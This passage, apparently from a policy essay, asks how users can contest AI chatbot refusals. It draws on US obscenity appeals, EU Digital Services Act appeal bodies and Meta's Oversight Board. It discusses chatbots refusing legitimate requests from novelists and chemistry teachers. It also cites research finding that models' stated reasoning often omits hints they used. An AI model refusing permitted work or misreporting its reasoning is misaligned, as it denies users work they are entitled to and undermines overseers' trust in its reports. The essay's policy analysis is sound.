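An auditor can find out who set a standard, but to get her scene, the novelist needs a way to object. She could argue that the chatbot misapplied its rules to her request, or that the rule on erotica is bad even if the chatbot applied it correctly. She could also object to how the company made the rule, for example because it consulted hardly anyone who reads novels like hers.

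American obscenity defendants raised all three kinds of objection. The cinema manager in *Jenkins* challenged the verdict on his film, the attendants in *Pope* challenged the rule for judging a work's value, and the publishers in *Hamling* challenged the make-up of the jury pool. Courts had to answer all three challenges, and only the publishers lost outright.

### What an obscenity defendant could count on

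*Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on the same day as *Miller* in 1973, began when investigators bought tickets for two films at an Atlanta cinema. Georgia filed a separate complaint against each film, so the owners knew what they had to defend. A judge watched both films, heard witnesses and examined photographs of the entrance, where a sign warned people offended by nudity not to enter. The owners could keep showing the films while they waited for a ruling. They won in the trial court but lost in Georgia's highest court, and the U.S. Supreme Court then sent the case back to be reconsidered under the *Miller* test.

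Appeal judges also looked at the material themselves. In *Roth*, Justice John Marshall Harlan had argued that whenever a work is suppressed, a reviewing court must decide for itself whether that suppression is constitutional. The justices held their basement screenings for this reason. Albert reports that Hugo Black stayed away and said he would pay to see such things. William Douglas never looked at the exhibits either, because he thought the First Amendment barred him from acting as a censor.

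### Reversals without reasons

Robert Redrup, a clerk at a New York newsstand, was convicted for selling two paperbacks to a plainclothes policeman. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction in 1967, along with judgments in companion cases from Arkansas and Kentucky. *Redrup v. New York*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, explains that the Court named three guideposts for obscenity laws: protecting children, protecting people who did not want to see the material, and preventing "pandering", or advertising that plays up sexual appeal. None applied to Redrup, and the Court said the judgments could not stand under any of the justices' competing tests.

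In many later cases the U.S. Supreme Court explained even less. In *Cobert v. New York* (1967), it accepted the case and reversed the judgment in one sentence, followed by a citation of *Redrup*. The order does not describe the material. Four justices noted that they would have upheld the conviction, so a single vote decided the case.

The practice protected defendants, who went free even when the justices in the majority disagreed about why. But William Brennan, dissenting in *Paris Adult Theatre*, wrote that these reversals gave legislators, lower courts and sellers "only the most obscure guidance". Eleven of the 31 reversals he listed begin within a fifteen-page span of the Court's official reports. Almost every case was marginal, and nobody could be certain a work was obscene until five justices had said so.

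Judges who tried to follow the U.S. Supreme Court's standards had no better idea what the Court wanted. In *Hoyt et al. v. Minnesota* (1970), Harry Blackmun objected to summarily reversing a trial court and six of Minnesota's seven justices, who had tried to apply those standards. He did not think they were so obviously wrong as to justify it.

### How often platform appeals succeed

People whose posts are removed from social media have had formal rights in the European Union since the Digital Services Act took full effect in February 2024. Article 17 requires a hosting service to give reasons when it restricts a user's content. Article 20 requires platforms to run an internal complaints system and gives users at least six months to complain, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body. Eleven such bodies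 existed by September 2026 (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026, *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*). All were free for users, and the platforms paid the costs whoever won.

The largest published report is Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026. The centre, based in Dublin, reviews decisions by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and others. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares several such bodies. User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, helped to write it. The figures for internal appeals come from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

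| Type of appeal | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| To the platform itself, over two years | 165 million | Platforms reversed 30% |
| To Appeals Centre Europe, which saw the content | 2,907 decisions | It disagreed with the platform in 59% |
| To Appeals Centre Europe, which never got the content | 7,378 decisions | Default decisions for the user |
| To User Rights, 2025 | 8,749 cases received, about half inadmissible | It found the platform unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases |

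None of these percentages is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people appeal mostly when they think they have a good case. The 84.4 per cent also includes cases users won because the platform had sent too little information. The figure was 72.1 per cent where User Rights carried out a substantive legal review.

Winning a challenge is often not enough, because the outside bodies' decisions are not binding. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok followed the recommendations of User Rights, one of these bodies, in nearly 90 per cent of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13 per cent. Thomas Hughes, who runs Appeals Centre Europe, replies that platforms must still engage in good faith and that the decisions reveal recurring faults. But he concedes in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026) that most of the hateful posts his body had ruled against in a large group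 of cases were still online.

A photographer in Czechia had a complaint much like the novelist's. Facebook removed an artistic nude in which both nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The photographer complained in December 2025, Appeals Centre Europe recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026. The centre overturned 48 per cent of the 229 removals for nudity or sexual activity that it could review. Its decisions took 65 days on average.

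The photographer won by showing that Facebook had broken its own rule. Appeals Centre Europe decides whether a platform followed its policies, including any exceptions based on human rights, and leaves general comments on those policies out of its decisions. A photographer who thought Meta should allow nipples would therefore have had to take that complaint elsewhere. Still, this test covers most disputes. According to Agence Europe, the Commission found that 99 per cent of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms rather than removing content that someone had reported as illegal.

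### How the Oversight Board changed a rule

Meta's Oversight Board can consider the rule applied to a post as well as the post itself. Meta created the Board in 2020 and funds it through a trust. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a particular post, but it only has to reply to the Board's policy recommendations.

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted pictures on Instagram to show the symptoms of breast cancer. Some included uncovered nipples, and an automated system removed the post. When the Board took up the case, Facebook, as Meta was then called, admitted a mistake, restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board continued with the case, and in January 2021 it pointed out that Facebook's detailed rules allowed such pictures to raise awareness of breast cancer, but Instagram's shorter guidelines didn't mention this exception. The company corrected the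 guidelines at the Board's request.

If the Board had accepted Facebook's argument, the user would have had the post back, just as Cobert got his reversal, but the next person would have faced the same misleading text. Still, the company conceded little, because it was only bringing its public wording into line with a rule it already had. In 2023, in a case about two posts Instagram had removed from a transgender and non-binary couple, the Board went further and recommended nudity rules that did not depend on a person's sex or gender. Meta promised only to study the idea, and the Czech photographer was still blurring nipples nearly three years later.

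The Board also hears very few of the appeals it receives. In 2023 it received about 400,000 and issued just over 50 decisions, or roughly one for every 7,500 appeals.

### What a chatbot user can do today

The novelist has several ways to respond to a refusal, but no right to a ruling on it.

| Channel | What it covers | What she can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Asking again or rephrasing | This request | Perhaps the scene, with no explanation |
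| Rating the answer or sending feedback | This refusal | No individual ruling |
| Appealing an account ban | The ban | A decision about the account |
| OpenAI's British complaint form | Automated moderation that breaks OpenAI's terms | A review by OpenAI |
| Commenting on the Model Spec | The rule | Possibly a change in a later version |

Rephrasing the request is the quickest option and often works, especially if the novelist explains that the characters are adults and the scene is from a novel. As with a *Redrup* reversal, she gets what she wanted, but nobody learns whether the next novelist will get the same result.

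An account ban is much easier to appeal than a refusal because it has a date, it affects an identifiable person, and the company can reverse it. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept appeals against bans. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists moderation decisions and appeals among the procedures it explains to European users. In Britain, OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* invites complaints from people who think the company has used "proactive technology" to moderate content in a way that breaks its terms. It is unclear whether a model's refusal counts as this kind of moderation. OpenAI promises to review complaints and consider how they might help it improve, but it does not promise to overturn any decisions.

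OpenAI says that public feedback has led to many changes in the Model Spec, and that people can use the published text to tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". That distinction would help the novelist frame her complaint, but the rule on erotica is not clear enough for her to know which applies to her case.

### Whether the EU's appeal rights cover chatbots

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest part of the Digital Services Act. *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* classes it as a very large online search engine and gives OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. Those duties do not include hearing the novelist's appeal. The appeal rules, Articles 20 and 21 of the *Digital Services Act*, are in the section on online platforms, which store what users provide and make it available to the public.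 Search engines are a separate category, and private chats are not made available to the public.

Google's *European Union Digital Services Act Resolution Options* likewise limits outside dispute settlement to services that the Act treats as online platforms.

Even if ChatGPT became an online platform, she would face a second obstacle. The appeal rights cover what a platform does to information a user has supplied, and the scene she wants has not been written yet. She would have a better claim over something she had published, such as a customised romance-writing version of ChatGPT in OpenAI's GPT Store. OpenAI listed that store among its services in its 2024 report under the Act, and the moderation it described there concerned user-provided content.

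The designation may still help her indirectly. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function and that the status of ordinary chat is unsettled. They argue that OpenAI may also have to assess the risks of the chat function as a "related system", and that approved researchers will be able to request data. A researcher might then show that ChatGPT refuses too many novelists, but no novelist could use that finding to demand that ChatGPT write a scene.

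Lawmakers have a chance to close this gap. On 4 December 2026 the Commission asked for evidence for its evaluation of how the Act is working. According to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026), the evaluation will cover internal complaints, outside dispute settlement and which services the Act covers.

### Why a refusal is harder to contest than a removed post

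Extending Articles 20 and 21 to chatbots would not be enough, because those articles rely on there being a decision to review. When Facebook removes a photograph, a reviewer can still look at it. A chatbot may refuse a request and grant the same one a minute later, since it generates each answer afresh and partly at random. If it refuses the novelist's request 70 per cent of the time, a reviewer who tries once has a 30 per cent chance of seeing no problem. To estimate the refusal rate to within 10 percentage points, the reviewer would need to repeat the request about 80 times on the same version of the model, which the company may have replaced by then.

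Many refusals are also invisible. If the chatbot ends a scene before the sex begins, the novelist may not realise that it has held anything back.

The chatbot's explanation may not give the real cause, either, because the chatbot generates it like any other text, by producing plausible words. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers slipped hints into test questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only about a quarter of the time. That model is now old, but the result is a good reason to test an explanation before accepting it. OpenAI's models don't always follow its written rules, and OpenAI points out that the product also includes monitoring and enforcement outside the model. Only the company can discover what stopped the scene, by running the request again with each layer switched off in turn.

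Finally, there is no public record of AI refusals. European platforms send their reasons for removing content to a database that anyone can search, but refusals stay in private conversations. Novelists with the same complaint may therefore each think theirs is an isolated case.

### Published cases

A company could publish a growing collection of difficult requests, with its decision and reasons for each. This would add to the few worked examples in documents like the Model Spec.

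There is some evidence that decisions based on precedents match a group's own judgements more closely than decisions based on general guidelines. Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang found this in four of the five groups and communities they studied, using both people and language models as decision-makers. They tested consistency with a group's views, so if only the company's staff had decided the past cases, decisions based on them would reflect the staff's views.

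The reasons matter as much as the outcomes. A list of approved scenes without explanations would have the same defect as the *Redrup* reversals, because a novelist whose scene differed slightly from every approved one could not tell which differences mattered. Publishing cases takes little work compared with hearing appeals, and for erotica it carries little risk if the company removes anything that identifies the user. For weapons, however, a detailed account of what the company allows and refuses could show people how to get around the rule.

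### Outside review panels

A panel could do for chatbots what the Oversight Board does for Meta, but it could not hear every appeal. If people sent a chatbot a billion requests a day, it refused 1 per cent of them, and users appealed one refusal in a thousand, the panel would receive 10,000 appeals a day, about as many as Appeals Centre Europe decided in a year. A machine would have to handle nearly all of them, and the panel would have to choose cases that represent many others.

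How a panel is funded can distort its work. Sullivan and colleagues argue that the per-dispute fees that platforms pay in the European system now reward quantity instead of quality. Sullivan has led an industry association whose members include large platforms, so he represents the side that pays, but the incentive he describes is real. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which outside researchers completed in 2026, also lists fees as one of five problem areas, along with eligibility, the exchange of case information, telling users about the service, and carrying out decisions. A chatbot panel would be better served by a fixed budget that neither side could cut after an unwelcome ruling. The panel would also need the power to bind the company in individual cases, because Meta seldom follows User Rights' decisions.

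People seeking dangerous help could also use appeals: someone refused a bomb recipe could learn from the reply which detail caused the refusal, then try again without it. Appeals Centre Europe excludes some subjects, including child sexual abuse material, and a chatbot panel could likewise decline to hear individual appeals about weapons, because releasing a bomb recipe can't be undone and does more harm than wrongly denying a novelist a love scene, which wastes an evening's work. The panel should still privately review a random sample of weapons refusals, since chatbots also refuse legitimate requests, such as those from chemistry teachers.

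Organised groups can influence which failures an appeals system brings to light. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed about 2,100 complaints about harmful posts that platforms had left up, and roughly half came from three organisations that campaign against hatred. Their complaints succeeded slightly more often than average, so there is no sign that they misused the system, but they did affect which failures it found. Opponents or producers of pornography could similarly influence a panel that reviews chatbot refusals. The panel could protect itself by drawing most of its cases at random from ordinary refusals and treating a thousand identical complaints as one argument.

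### Standing citizens' groups

A panel of experts is well placed to judge whether a refusal followed the rule, but it has a weaker claim to decide whether the rule is right. A permanent group of citizens could help decide that. OpenAI's and Anthropic's public exercises ended once they had produced results, so nobody could take a new objection to the same group.

The German-speaking region of Belgium has run a permanent system of citizens' assemblies since 2019. A council of 24 citizens serves for 18 months at a time and chooses subjects for larger assemblies, whose members the organisers draw by lot. The regional parliament must respond to an assembly's recommendations and explain any it rejects. This shows that a small community can sustain such a body, but a region of fewer than 80,000 people, unlike an international body, doesn't have to decide which countries should have seats. Random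 selection also makes an assembly harder to capture, because a campaign cannot send its own supporters.

Citizens' decisions would not automatically satisfy the people who lose. In a 2022 experiment, Christina Pan and colleagues showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and varied who had supposedly made them. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than juries of users, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it. They were reacting to brief descriptions rather than to a body they knew, but the results are a reason to have citizens set rules and experts decide individual cases.

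### The novelist's complaint under a combined system

The best arrangement would use all three proposals in sequence. When ChatGPT refused the scene, it would show the novelist a reference number, the rule it had applied and a button to contest the refusal. If she pressed the button, the company's software would repeat her request many times, with and without each filter, and compare the results with the published cases. If an earlier case about a serious novel covered hers, she would get the scene within minutes and the company would record a fault.

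If no earlier case covered her request, it would join a pool of similar ones. The panel might choose hers to decide whether a novel in progress is an artistic context in which erotica is "appropriate". It would read the request, the surrounding chapter if she agreed to share it, and a sample of the chatbot's replies. At the pace of the European bodies, this would take about two months. She would probably have written the scene herself by then, so the ruling would mainly benefit later novelists.

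If the panel decided that the rule clearly forbids the scene, she could ask the citizens' group to consider the rule itself. The group would hear from novelists, child-safety specialists and the company, and would have to state what error rate it would accept in the age check. The company could reject the group's recommendation, but it would have to do so by a fixed date and publish its reasons.

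A complaint about the process itself, such as a claim that the company drew up the list for the citizens' lottery unfairly, should go to the independent auditor, because neither the panel nor the citizens' group could credibly judge the procedure that appointed it.
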